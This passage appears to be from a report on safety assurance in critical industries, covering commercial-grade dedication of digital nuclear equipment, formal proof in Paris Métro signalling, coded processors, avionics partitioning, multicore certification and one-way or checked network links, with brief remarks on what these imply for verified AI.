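Utilities developed dedication in the late 1980s, mainly for mechanical and electrical parts. EPRI's 1996 guideline extended it to digital equipment, and the NRC accepted the method the following year. The dedicator, the person or organisation responsible for dedication, can be the plant's owner, the manufacturer or a third company. The dedicator must work under its own Appendix B quality programme.

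The dedicator first defines what the product must do in the plant, including how it should behave when something goes wrong, based partly on a failure analysis. For software, the requirements must also cover unused and prohibited functions, because manufacturers design commercial equipment to be flexible, and an operator may be able to enter a mode that the plant doesn't need and that interferes with safety.

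From these requirements the dedicator selects the critical characteristics, the properties that together give reasonable assurance that the product will perform its safety function. EPRI sorts them into three groups:

- Physical characteristics include the size, the power supply and the software version.
- Performance characteristics include accuracy, response time and behaviour when a signal is lost.
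- Dependability covers reliability, the quality of the design, and how the supplier controls changes and reports problems.

Dependability is the group of characteristics that most distinguishes digital equipment from other parts. Inspection and testing alone usually can't establish it, because it results largely from how the developers worked.

The dedicator has four methods for checking the characteristics, and every critical characteristic has to pass.

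| Method | What the dedicator does | Limitation for software |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and inspections | Measures and tests the product | Cannot usually establish dependability alone |
| Survey of the supplier | Examines how the supplier designs, tests and controls its products | Needs the supplier's cooperation |
| Source verification | Inspects work while the supplier is doing it | Comes too late for software that already exists |
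| Performance record | Reviews how the product and supplier have done in the past | Counts only if the past use is similar enough |

Digital devices usually need several of these methods, and EPRI recommends all except source verification for many devices. One EPRI example shows how much simplicity helps. A plant wants to replace an analogue control-room meter with a digital one that displays a single variable. Thousands of the digital meters have worked for several years in other industries. The meter has one function, no software settings, and a design that has barely changed in three generations.

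The plant buys three meters and tests their accuracy, range and response time. It cuts the power and the input signal to see whether an operator would notice the loss. A laboratory checks that the meter withstands earthquakes and electromagnetic interference. The operators have a second meter for the same variable and can also work out its value from other instruments. EPRI considers a visit to the manufacturer unnecessary in these circumstances. The plant still records the software version, so that a later delivery with a different version will prompt a new evaluation.

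A controller with many functions needs far more work. The dedicator may have to study its software architecture, its self-checks and how it can fail. This requires help from the original developer, which may be several companies removed from the seller. Guerra and colleagues note that manufacturers consider their software valuable intellectual property and may have little reason to help. EPRI suggests paying them for their time and signing agreements to protect their secrets. Even so, nuclear power is a small part of most commercial suppliers' business, so they are unlikely to do much extra for it.

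Dedication provides evidence that a product was already good enough, but does not improve it. EPRI warns that a product with a critical shortcoming may be impossible to dedicate at any price. Success in one role does not qualify a product for another. A plant that uses the same device in many places to save money may lose some of the diversity that protects it from common-cause failure.

The plant must keep the dedication valid for as long as it uses the device. Before installing a new software version, it evaluates the changes and may have to repeat some tests. It can decline the update, but if it falls too far behind, the supplier may stop supporting the version it runs. A product that changed every few weeks, as many AI services do, would be very expensive to keep dedicated.

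### Who must report defects

Part 21 of the NRC's regulations makes the dedicator responsible for evaluating defects, reporting them and keeping auditable records. If a third company does the dedication, both it and the plant's owner have duties to report to the regulator. These duties do not settle who pays for damage.

The commercial manufacturer usually cannot judge whether a defect threatens a reactor, because it doesn't know how the plant uses its product. But it may be the first to learn of the defect, perhaps from a customer in another industry. EPRI therefore advises the plant to agree on a notification procedure before buying. This lets the manufacturer sell to nuclear plants without taking on all the obligations of a nuclear supplier. The dedicator takes on those obligations, along with the risk of never being warned about a defect.

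### An industrial certificate in place of a survey

Surveying a supplier is expensive, and the result depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement. The NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022), an advance copy of Regulatory Guide 1.250, endorses NEI 17-06, which lets a plant use an industrial certificate instead of the usual survey when assessing dependability. The guide was in the NRC's list of current guidance by December 2023.

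The certificate shows that a product meets IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment. Like the railway standards, IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs). A certifying company examines the product's design, development and manufacture, estimates its failure rates, and analyses its record in use. A safety manual gives the buyer the conditions under which the certificate applies.

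The plant doesn't have to repeat the certifier's work, but it has to establish that the certifier is competent, in effect dedicating the certifier's service. It does this by observing either a certification or the accreditation process, in which a national body assesses the certifier. In 2021 the NRC's staff watched the American accreditation body assess the certifier exida. They concluded that the process had many parallels with Appendix B and was a reliable way to verify dependability.

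The 2022 text attaches several conditions:

- Someone from the US nuclear industry must observe each certifier's process every three years. Plants can share the work, but each remains responsible for its adequacy.
- The certifier must have recognised accreditation, because some companies offer SIL certificates without it.
- The plant must confirm each certificate with the company that issued it, to rule out forgeries and expired certificates.
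- The NRC endorsed only the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. A plant that relies on a later edition must check that the relevant requirements have not changed.

The certificate covers only dependability, so the plant still has to check the product's physical and performance characteristics and show that it suits its role. In the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1402*, the staff expected the new route to reduce industry's costs but did not estimate by how much.

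European countries differ in how much weight they give such a certificate. Guerra and colleagues, whose study Nordic nuclear companies financed, found that Finnish plants usually accept a certificate and safety manual as sufficient evidence for a commercial device in a less critical role. For a safety-critical role, the plants also assess the supplier's quality management. In Britain, a certificate is neither necessary nor sufficient. A British plant must show that the developers worked well, typically by using a questionnaire based on IEC 61508, and must separately obtain independent checks of the finished product.

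At one Swedish plant, a certificate has no formal role, although it often means the manufacturer has useful documents ready. The most important evidence is a record of successful operation, and a device without one may first be used in a role that does not affect safety. Swedish experts would therefore find a certificate more useful if it were based on operating experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency instead prefers certificates based on how the developers worked. There is a reason to favour the agency's view for protection systems, because years of normal operation may never include the rare conditions in which they have to act.

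### Suppliers left the nuclear market

Plants turned to commercial products partly because nuclear ones were becoming scarce. EPRI reported in 1996 that market conditions had led many suppliers to discontinue their Appendix B programmes. The remaining nuclear products tended to be inflexible and had little operating history. They were also expensive because few buyers shared the cost of development. Some suppliers had also cut back technical support.

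EPRI did not say how many suppliers had left. Its working group was mostly utilities and equipment companies, which had an interest in making commercial products acceptable, though one member came from the NRC. Later European evidence supports EPRI's account. Guerra and colleagues report that Finnish plants prefer equipment certified to nuclear standards but often cannot find it. They add that a plant looking for a device without software may find that nobody makes one any more, and that a custom design may cost too much.

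Rules that require nuclear plants to buy qualified equipment cannot make companies supply it. When the nuclear market became unattractive, some suppliers left, and the industry developed ways to qualify products designed for larger markets. Regulation may likewise fail to sustain a niche for verified AI.

### Digital turbines and analogue protection

By 2018, US plants had largely finished converting non-safety-related systems, including turbine and feedwater control, to digital equipment, which NEI said had taken about 20 years. Safety-related upgrades were only beginning, and NEI expected the first ones to be on the periphery of the safety systems, in equipment such as chillers, relays, circuit breakers, recorders and the auxiliary equipment of emergency generators. Many reactor protection systems remained analogue.

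The rules are one explanation for this split, and NEI's 2023 draft describes common-cause failure as a significant obstacle to modernisation. Economics probably contributed too. A better turbine controller can increase a plant's output or prevent an expensive shutdown, but a protection system does nothing visible on most days, so replacing a working analogue one brings little revenue as long as spare parts are available.

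Other countries adopted digital protection much earlier. France used it in its 1,300-megawatt reactors from the mid-1980s. Britain's Sizewell B, which began operating in 1995, has a computerised primary protection system and a secondary one that uses magnetic logic instead of software, so a bug in the first should not disable the second. British assessors also used mathematical analysis to compare the primary system's code with its specification.

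These examples show that reactor protection can use computers even where diversity is required. But the comparison with the United States is imperfect, because the French reactors and Sizewell B were new. Their designers could plan the digital system, its backup and the safety case together, whereas most American plants already had approved analogue systems, and their owners had to justify replacing them.

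The Oconee plant in South Carolina was the first in the United States to make a full replacement. Its owner, Duke Energy, applied in 2005, withdrew the application and submitted a new one in January 2008. The NRC approved it two years later, and Duke converted the first of the three reactors in 2011. Few plants followed. In September 2022 Constellation applied to replace several analogue protection systems at its two Limerick reactors in Pennsylvania with a single digital platform, and the NRC approved the plan in 2025. That review also took at least two years, even though Constellation could draw on the NRC's experience with Oconee.

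### The rules in late 2026

In November 2026 the NRC proposed to make such upgrades easier. A regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets US plants make some changes without the agency's prior approval. Guidance from 2002, with a supplement from 2018, explains how to apply the regulation to digital equipment. Some of the guidance's wording seemed to rule out using this procedure to replace a reactor protection system or the system that starts emergency cooling. The NRC called this a "mistaken impression" and proposed removing the wording, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The 30-day comment period began on 20 November, so the change was not yet final in early December.

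The draft would still require plants to consider common-cause failure. A plant needs prior approval for a change that could cause a malfunction with a different result from those in its existing safety analysis, and the failure of all four channels at once could be such a malfunction. The 2018 supplement lets plants use a qualitative assessment to show that the likelihood of failure is sufficiently low. A plant may be able to show this for a chiller by pointing to its simple design and good operating record, but it will be harder for a new protection platform with a lot of software. Some plants may therefore still need the kind of review that Oconee and Limerick went through.

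A much larger revision of nuclear regulation was also under way. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reform its rules and speed up licensing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* noted in September 2026 that the agency had almost finished proposing the rules the order called for. One proposal, which gHale (2026) summarises in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, would change the licensing and oversight of both existing and new plants and make more use of risk estimates.

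The proposals are not yet law. gHale (2026) reports in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the first major change to the reactor regulations to become final under the order came in October. It lets companies applying to build commercial reactors use test data and analyses from government demonstration projects, but it does not directly affect digital protection systems.

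## How railway signalling keeps its safety function small enough to prove

In much metro signalling, proof has replaced most tests of the individual parts of the safety software, whereas in aviation it replaces only some tests. This was possible largely because engineers reduced the safety function to a few rules about where trains are and how fast they may go.

### A junction with two routes

According to the *Statement of Scope* (2020) from ORR, Britain's rail regulator, an interlocking prevents conflicting routes by setting and locking a safe route before it lets any train proceed.

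Suppose a branch joins a main line at one set of points, the movable rails that connect one track to another. A signal on each line controls entry to the junction. The points can lie for the main line, lie for the branch, or be moving between the two. A sensor detects whether a train is on the track over the points. The safety rule has three parts:

- (main signal green) → (points lie for main line) ∧ (track clear)
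- (branch signal green) → (points lie for branch) ∧ (track clear)
- (points moving) → (track clear)

The arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". The rule doesn't need to separately forbid two green signals, because the points cannot lie both ways at once.

The points have three positions, each of the two signals is red or green, and the track is clear or occupied, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. Only seven of them satisfy the rule. The interlocking program starts with both signals red, the track clear and the points lying for the main line. It turns a signal green only if the points lie the right way and the track is clear, and it moves the points only if both signals are red and the track is clear. When a train passes a green signal, the signal turns red.

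| Points | Signals | Track | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | Both red | Clear | Main signal turns green, or points start moving |
| Main line | Main green | Clear | A train enters, or the signaller cancels the route |
| Main line | Both red | Occupied | The train leaves |
| Moving | Both red | Clear | The points reach their new position |
| Branch | Both red | Clear | Branch signal turns green, or points start moving |
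| Branch | Branch green | Clear | A train enters, or the signaller cancels the route |
| Branch | Both red | Occupied | The train leaves |

A model checker, a tool that explores every reachable state, would start from the first row, follow every possible event, and find only these seven states. If the programmer forgot to check the track before moving the points, the tool would find a dangerous sequence in which the main signal turns green, a train enters, and the points move underneath it.

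The junction can still be dangerous after the program passes this check. Suppose the signaller cancels a route when a train is already too close to stop. The signal turns red while the track over the points is still clear, so the program may move the points just as the train arrives. In the model, every train stops at a red signal, so the check doesn't catch this. Real interlockings keep the route locked until the train has passed or has had time to stop.

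A large station has too many states to list. A prover can instead show that the rule holds at the start and that no single event can break it, so the rule always holds.

### Standards and integrity levels

Three European standards cover this work. EN 50126 describes how to manage safety over a system's whole life, including the hazard analysis. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling equipment and requires a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough (Railway News, *What is EN 50129?*, 2024). EN 50716, the successor to EN 50128, covers software.

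For each dangerous situation, the hazard analysis sets a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency. Engineers divide this rate among the functions that could cause the situation, and each function's share determines its safety integrity level.

| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 11,400 years |
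| 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,140 years |
| 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 114 years |
| 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 11 years |
| Basic Integrity | Above 10^-5 | No set limit |

These limits apply to each function. A country with 1,000 level 4 functions, all failing as often as the upper limit allows, would have a dangerous failure about every 11 years.

Engineers calculate such rates for random hardware faults. For software, the level instead determines how carefully they must work, as it does in aviation. The software standard grades techniques for each level, and Leuschel (2021) notes in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* that formal methods are "highly recommended" at levels 3 and 4. Other techniques with that grade include static analysis, which examines code without running it, and measuring how much of the code the tests run.

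A supplier can omit a highly recommended technique if it justifies its alternative to the assessor. It can therefore reach Level 4 with reviews and tests instead of proof. The standard made proof acceptable, but suppliers needed another reason to use it.

### Why proof suited the railways

Much of an interlocking consists of true-or-false conditions like those at the junction. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, describe how the program computes equations over these conditions from sensor readings. They work for ClearSy, the French company behind the widely used proof tool Atelier B. One of ClearSy's small safety computers can update 50,000 such equations a second, enough for light rail.

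A train's automatic pilot also needs numbers, but the physics is simple because a train can only move along its track. A train travelling at speed v and braking with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that distance is 200 metres. On a 3% downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration to about 0.7, which increases the distance to about 280 metres. The safety software needs the train's position, its speed and the slopes ahead so that it can apply the emergency brake in time.

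Engineers can also simplify the surroundings. On line 14 of the Paris Métro, doors along the platform edge keep people off the track, so the software doesn't have to recognise a person on the rails. Main-line railways are considering machine learning for that task.

A train can also usually reach a safe state by stopping. Other software can drive the train and keep it on time, while the safety software only has to intervene when the train breaks a rule. If the safety software detects a fault in itself, it can stop the train as well. The proof therefore doesn't have to show that the train will reach the next station.

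An aircraft in flight has no such state. If its flight-control computers all shut down, it cannot wait in the air for a repair, so the software has to keep producing correct commands until landing. A reactor is an intermediate case, because the protection system can shut it down but the fuel still needs cooling afterwards.

Stopping a train can be dangerous. A train on fire in a tunnel may be safer if it continues to a station, and passengers on a stranded train may climb down onto the track. Staff may also have to move trains by manual procedures without the interlocking's protection. But these dangers usually develop slowly enough for people to respond, unlike a loss of control in the air.

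Formal methods have some use in aviation, where Airbus has proved properties of individual functions. Lecomte and colleagues have nonetheless heard potential customers object that the methods work for trains, which move in one dimension, but not for planes, which move in three. This difference matters more for the specification than for the proofs, because nobody can describe safe flight in rules as short as those for a junction. Verified AI would share the railways' advantage in tasks where stopping is safe and the forbidden actions are easy to list.

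### Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998 with no drivers. Its operator, RATP, had earlier gone through the very difficult development of SACEM, a speed-control system dating from 1977 for the Paris region's express railways. In 1993, RATP decided to promote a formal method called B for the new line, so the initial demand for proof came from a customer with a specific problem.

With B, engineers write a program in stages and prove that each stage agrees with the one before. Suppose the program must refuse a route if a train occupies any section of it:

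1. The engineers turn the ordinary-language requirement into an abstract specification. It has a set of occupied sections and a rule that the program may grant a route only if none of its sections is in the set. How the program should check this is left open.
2. Atelier B generates proof obligations, which are mathematical statements that someone must prove. One might be that no operation can break a safety rule. The tool proves most of them automatically, and people guide it through the rest.
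3. The engineers refine the specification by replacing abstract objects with ones that a computer can store. The set becomes a list with a true-or-false entry for each section, and new proof obligations require the list to match the set.
4. They write the detailed steps, such as a loop that looks up each section of the route. The language for this stage, called B0, has no sets or statements about "every" section, as Leuschel (2024), in *Programming in B*, explains. If the loop stopped one section too early, at least one proof obligation would be false, and the proof would fail.
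5. A translator converts the result into an ordinary programming language. For line 14 this was Ada.

The specification must be more abstract than the program, because if the engineers copied the program's loop into it, they would prove only that they had copied the loop correctly.

Line 14's safety software has more than 110,000 lines of B, which were translated into 86,000 lines of Ada. The tool automatically proved about 92% of the roughly 27,800 proof obligations, leaving about 2,200 for people to prove. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021) gives figures for the later driverless shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a much larger controller, and Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical automatic pilot.

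| Software | Lines of B | Lines of Ada | Proof obligations | Proved automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 | 110,000 | 86,000 | 27,800 | 92% |
| Roissy shuttle | – | 158,000 | 43,600 | 97% |
| Typical automatic pilot | 101,000 | – | 23,000 | 83% |
| Larger controller | 500,000 | 300,000 | 160,000 | Most |

For the typical automatic pilot, the 17% of proofs that are not automated still number about 3,900. Modelling also took a lot of labour. At Roissy, the abstract model accounted for 55% of it, including the time engineers spent analysing documents and asking questions about the requirements, and the more concrete model accounted for 24%.

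*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presented line 14 as a success within a year of its opening. More than two decades later, Lecomte and colleagues reported that nobody had found a bug in the proved software after the proof was complete, in later tests or in service. ClearSy has a commercial interest in this result, and nobody built the same system without B for comparison. Still, two decades of daily service is strong evidence that the method can keep coding errors out of a program of this size.

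Siemens has since adapted the line 14 product for metros in many cities, and about 100 metro lines use an Alstom system whose code comes partly from B. Siemens and Alstom are the two largest signalling suppliers in Europe, so the method's wide use reflects the decisions of very few companies.

### What the proofs left out

The proofs did not cover everything that line 14 depends on, and later projects have had similar gaps:

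- **Requirements.** People still had to judge whether the abstract specification captured what the railway needed. Later projects have extended proof to some of this reasoning. For New York's line 7 in 2012, engineers used a related method, Event-B, to check the argument that trains, equipment and operating procedures together would be safe. They split it into models of one or two pages that people without specialist training could read.
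- **Other software.** The typical automatic pilot has about 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that don't affect safety. B proofs also do not establish that a program runs on time, or that the basic software underneath it works.
- **Proof rules.** Atelier B's users can add mathematical rules to help the tool, and a false rule could let it accept a false statement. The typical automatic pilot needed 3,000 added rules. The tool proved 85% of them, and people proved the other 450 or so by hand.
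- **Track data.** Software that works correctly can still endanger a train if it has the wrong position for a signal.

*Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) reports that the line 14 engineers kept the track data in the same B project as the software. This becomes difficult with larger data sets. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* (Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues) explains that the proof for the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, relied on assumptions about the track layout that engineers had to validate separately.

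People used to do such checks by hand, typically taking more than six months to compare 100,000 items with 1,000 rules while the data kept changing. An automatic tool now takes minutes once someone has written the rules. But it can only check data against other data and rules, so surveyors still have to measure the track correctly. Data can also go missing in service, as happened on the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017, when temporary speed limits did not reach the trains.

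### The vital coded processor

A proof about a program assumes that the computer runs it correctly. If a faulty memory chip changes a 5 into a 13, even a program proved correct can calculate the wrong braking distance. French engineers developed the vital coded processor for SACEM to deal with this problem, and line 14 uses it too. The technique adds a check to every number so that an ordinary microprocessor can perform safety calculations.

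In a simplified version, each variable has a fixed signature s, and the computer stores its value x as

X = A·x + s

where A is a constant larger than any signature. Dividing X by A leaves the remainder s, whatever the value of x.

Let A be 97. One variable has the value 5 and the signature 11, so the computer stores 97 × 5 + 11 = 496. Another has the value 7 and the signature 20, so it stores 699. The sum is 1,195, or 97 × 12 + 31. The answer is 12, and the remainder is 31, which is the sum of the two signatures. The remainder doesn't depend on the values, so a tool can calculate it from the source program in advance. Several kinds of error would change it:

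- If a memory fault adds 8 to the sum, the remainder is 39.
- If the processor skips the addition and returns the first number, the remainder is 11.
- If the processor fetches a different variable that also has the value 7, but has the signature 40, the remainder is 51. The check detects the error even though the answer happens to be right.

The full scheme also adds a number that changes in every cycle, which exposes values left over from earlier cycles. A separate circuit compares the final remainder with the expected one. If they differ, the circuit removes the train's permission to move, and the train brakes.

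A random error has about a 1 in 97 chance of leaving the right remainder in this example. If A were about 2^48, the chance would be roughly 1 in 3 × 10^14. Programs run more slowly because the processor has to do extra arithmetic for every operation.

The code complements proof because it detects faults in running the program, but not faults in the program itself. If a programmer uses the wrong formula for braking distance, the tool will calculate the signature for that formula, and the check will pass.

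### Interlockings on commercial servers

Another way to detect hardware errors is to run several copies of a program and compare their results. Signalling suppliers have usually done this on special computers, which become obsolete and are expensive to replace. Siemens has developed a platform called the Distributed Smart Safe System (DS3) that uses ordinary servers.

*Interlocking in the Cloud* (Steffens, 2024) describes a design in which at least two copies of each safety program run on separate processors and a voting program compares their results. Each copy arranges its data in memory differently, so a fault in the servers or their Linux operating system should affect the copies differently and make them disagree. A third copy lets trains keep running if one server fails, or while staff replace a server or install a security update.

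This diversity is meant to catch faults in the hardware and operating system. It does not protect against a bug in the program that every copy runs, which is the kind of common-cause failure that most worries nuclear regulators. If the interlocking logic lacks the rule that keeps a route locked in front of an approaching train, all the copies will issue the same command to move the points.

In 2020, Siemens and Austria's railway operator ÖBB put DS3 into service at Achau station. Global Railway Review's *ÖBB and Siemens Mobility first digital interlocking architecture in operation* (2020) called it the first approval of a level 4 interlocking on commercial hardware. The project kept the interlocking logic and data that the customer had already approved and changed only the platform underneath. Steffens, who works for Siemens, reported 100% availability after four years. That is encouraging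 for reliability, but one station's record is little evidence of how often the system would make a dangerous error, because such errors should be far too rare to observe there.

Siemens also sells a server-based system called Signaling X. In November 2025 it demonstrated a metro version on a test track in Singapore, running on three commercial servers, two of which must always be running. Sebayang, whose travel Siemens paid for, notes in *Signaling X* that new Siemens projects in Singapore and Oslo did not yet use the system. In September 2026, Bahnblogstelle's *Siemens Mobility testet Signaling X erstmals im deutschen Nahverkehr* reported the system's first trial in German local transport, with Rostock's tram operator.

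Germany's main-line railway is at an earlier stage. DB InfraGO, which runs the network, wants to put signalling programs from different suppliers on shared servers in its own data centres. This requires virtualisation software, which divides a physical server into several virtual ones. *The virtualisation of safety architectures in Control Command and Signalling* (Ansar and Wissmann, 2026) compares two designs for the company. In one, the virtualisation software is certified and guarantees that programs cannot interfere with each other. In the other, it is an ordinary commercial product, and each supplier adds a safety layer that detects its failures.

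They prefer the second design for existing interlockings, because most suppliers already have a safety layer and would have to change less. The virtualisation software would also be easier to replace. But the safety layer needs direct information about the hardware, and the component that provides this information has to be part of the safety case. The certified design may be better for onboard equipment that needs strict timing, and for new suppliers without their own safety layer. DB InfraGO plans to pursue the second design in future pilots.

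A common European design is also unfinished. *System Architecture* (June 2026), a draft from EU Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, describes a platform that would run railway systems on virtualised commercial hardware. Programs that need only Basic Integrity could use the platform without the safety layer, so critical and less critical software could share servers.

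## Separating and monitoring unverified software

Critical and ordinary software can safely share an aircraft, a power plant or even a computer if no fault in the ordinary software can make the critical software behave hazardously. Which behavior is hazardous depends on whether the system has a safe state it can fall back to. A faulty network may delay a railway's messages, for example, as long as the trains then stop. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so a faulty program on board must not stop the flight-control software.

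Engineers limit the harm that unverified software can do in three ways. They isolate ordinary software to keep it from affecting critical software. They allow ordinary software to inform people but not to control equipment. They also let complex software that nobody has fully verified control equipment, while a small trusted program monitors it and overrides it when it becomes dangerous.

### From separate computers to partitions

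Airliners traditionally had separate computers for each function, such as the autopilot and the flight management system. The computers exchanged data but shared little else. Rushby notes that a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not destroy that system's ability to calculate.

Separate computers contain faults well but waste resources. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, estimated that the main functions of a large airliner used up to 50 processors between them. Each processor needed space, power, cooling and maintenance, and a single faulty one could prevent take-off. Designers therefore began to run several functions on a shared computer, an approach called integrated modular avionics. The Boeing 777 was an early example.

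A faulty program on a shared computer could overwrite another program's memory or monopolise the processor. Unless something prevents this, every program needs as much evidence as the most critical one. A level D maintenance recorder that shared a computer with a level A autopilot would then have to meet 71 objectives instead of 26. Rushby adds that this expense discourages manufacturers from including software that is useful for safety but not essential, such as continuous self-tests.

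Partitioning uses hardware and the operating system to stop programs from disturbing each other. Rushby's "gold standard" is that a shared computer should stop faults from spreading as effectively as an ideal system in which every program has its own processor and wiring. A simpler version is that the software in one partition must behave and perform the same whatever the software in the others does. Engineers can then test a program while the other partitions are empty and expect the same results when they are full.

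Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, starts from a mathematical version of this idea that came from computer security:

O(⟦w⟧, v) = O(⟦P(w, u)⟧, v)

Here u and v are two programs, w is the sequence of instructions the computer runs, and ⟦w⟧ is the state of the computer afterwards. O picks out the part of that state that v can read. P(w, u) is w with u's instructions removed. The equation means that v reads the same results whether or not u has run.

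This is too strict for an aircraft, where one program often needs another's data. Di Vito's model instead allows a shared computer to produce only results that separate computers could also have produced. The model covers memory but not timing, so a design could satisfy it and still let one program delay another.

### A schedule for two programs

Most processors protect memory with a memory management unit, a circuit that checks every address a program uses. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives the circuit a table of the addresses that belong to each partition. If the maintenance recorder tries to write to the autopilot's memory, the circuit blocks the attempt and the kernel takes over. Developers can instead add the checks to the program itself. Rushby cites a version that slowed programs by only 4%.

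To protect time, the kernel follows a fixed schedule. Krodel and Romanski (2007), in *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems*, explain how this works under ARINC 653, an industry standard for the interface between aircraft programs and the operating system. The system integrator, the company that combines the programs on one computer, writes a table of time slots, and the kernel repeats it indefinitely. Suppose the table covers 100 milliseconds:

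| Time slot (ms) | Program |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Autopilot (level A) |
| 20–50 | Maintenance recorder (level D) |
| 50–70 | Autopilot (level A) |
| 70–100 | Maintenance recorder (level D) |

The autopilot never needs more than 15 milliseconds in a slot, so it has 5 to spare. Suppose the recorder enters an endless loop at 30 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds a timer interrupts it. The kernel saves the recorder's place and restores the autopilot's, so the autopilot starts on time. The aircraft loses some maintenance data but flies normally.

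A fixed schedule wastes processor time. If the autopilot has two 20-millisecond slots in every 100 milliseconds and usually finishes in 6 milliseconds each time, the processor is idle for 28 of those 100 milliseconds. An operating system could share out this idle time by priority, but Rushby notes in *Partitioning and Protection* that a fixed schedule is simpler to assure, although it can make the programs harder to design.

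Under ARINC 653, partitions exchange messages through ports that the integrator has connected in advance. A health monitor in the operating system detects errors and responds as the integrator has specified, for instance by restarting one partition. Under DO-297, the aviation guidance on shared computers, the platform supplier provides the hardware and core software, each application supplier keeps to agreed limits on memory and time, and the integrator shows that everything works together.

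Partitioning can also make updates cheaper. Krodel (2004), in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, suggests that recertification may cost less if a change stays inside one partition and does not affect the other partitions' memory or the schedule. The recorder's supplier could then release a new version without repeating all of the autopilot's tests.

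But separation makes the parts that enforce it critical. Di Vito specifies that the kernel must meet at least the level of the most critical program, so a single level A program requires a level A kernel even if the other ten programs are level D. Rushby mentions start-up configurations with hundreds of thousands of lines, and a mistake in one could give two programs the same memory. Compliance with ARINC 653 is not enough either. Rapita Systems points out that the standard defines what partitioning should do but not how to assure that it works.

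Some resources, such as the processor's cache, are difficult to divide. The cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If the recorder fills the cache with its own data, the autopilot has to reload its data from slower memory when its slot begins. The autopilot's results are still correct, but they might take 17 milliseconds instead of 15. The kernel can make this delay predictable by emptying the cache at every switch, but then the delay occurs every time.

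### Why multicore chips weaken the guarantee

A multicore chip has several processors, or cores, that run programs at the same time. If the integrator moves the recorder to a second core, it runs alongside the autopilot, but the two programs still share a path to the main memory.

Suppose the autopilot spends 10 of its 15 milliseconds on 100,000 memory reads of 100 nanoseconds each. If every read waits for one of the recorder's, the reads take 20 milliseconds and the autopilot needs 25 in total. It overruns its 20-millisecond slot, even though the recorder has used only its own memory. The schedule cannot prevent this because it controls when programs run, not when they read from memory.

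One remedy is to limit the recorder's use of memory. If the recorder can make only 20,000 reads during the autopilot's slot, it can delay the autopilot by at most 2 milliseconds, so the autopilot finishes within 17 milliseconds.

EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) applies when a chip has at least two active cores and any of its software is level A, B or C. Developers must find the "interference channels" through which programs can affect each other, and verify that their countermeasures work. They must also show that the programs' combined demand never exceeds what the chip can supply. If a chip failure could still be dangerous, they may need a safety net elsewhere in the aircraft that gives protection whatever caused the failure. The guidance assumes each program stays on the core where it started.

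Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193*, count ten objectives in that guidance for levels A and B and six for level C. They observe that it specifies what developers must achieve but not how, and that British military aviation still treats safety-critical multicore chips as novel.

IBM introduced the first multicore processor in 2001, and Sharp and colleagues estimate that such chips took about 20 years to reach aircraft. They mainly blame the chips' unpredictable delays, but also note that aerospace companies buy too few chips to influence their design. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) gave American manufacturers their own guidance in January 2024. That September, Collins Aerospace announced the first FAA approval of equipment with every core in use, according to ASD News' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever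 FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024). The company said the equipment, a cockpit display, had 75% more capability than one with a single-core processor. Multicore chips were slow to move from the commodity tier to the critical one largely because they were hard to isolate.

### Connections to untrusted networks

A reactor protection system has to send readings to other computers so that the plant's staff can see them. Incoming data could carry errors or an attack, so many plants use a one-way link. The protection system's side has an optical transmitter, the other side has only a receiver, and no cable leads back. Even an attacker with complete control of the outside network cannot send a command through such a link.

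The receiver cannot confirm that a message arrived, so the transmitter keeps sending new readings. If some go missing, the staff lose information, but the protection system can still shut down the reactor. The link does not protect against errors or malicious software that arrive another way, such as on the portable computer an engineer uses to change a setting.

Trains need instructions from outside, so a railway cannot rely on one-way links. The European standard EN 50159 instead lets safety equipment communicate over an ordinary network if the equipment at each end checks every message as though the network were unreliable or hostile.

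| What could happen to a message | How the receiver can detect it |
|---|---|
| Its contents change | A code calculated from the contents no longer matches |
| It is lost, repeated or out of order | The sequence number is wrong |
| It arrives late | The time stamp is too old |
| It comes from or goes to the wrong equipment | The identifiers are wrong |
| An attacker forges it | The sender lacks the secret key needed to make a valid code |

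Suppose a control centre allows a train to proceed for two kilometres and then withdraws the permission. The network delivers the first message a minute late, after the withdrawal. The contents are intact, but the time stamp is old, so the train ignores the message. If the train receives no valid message for too long, it brakes.

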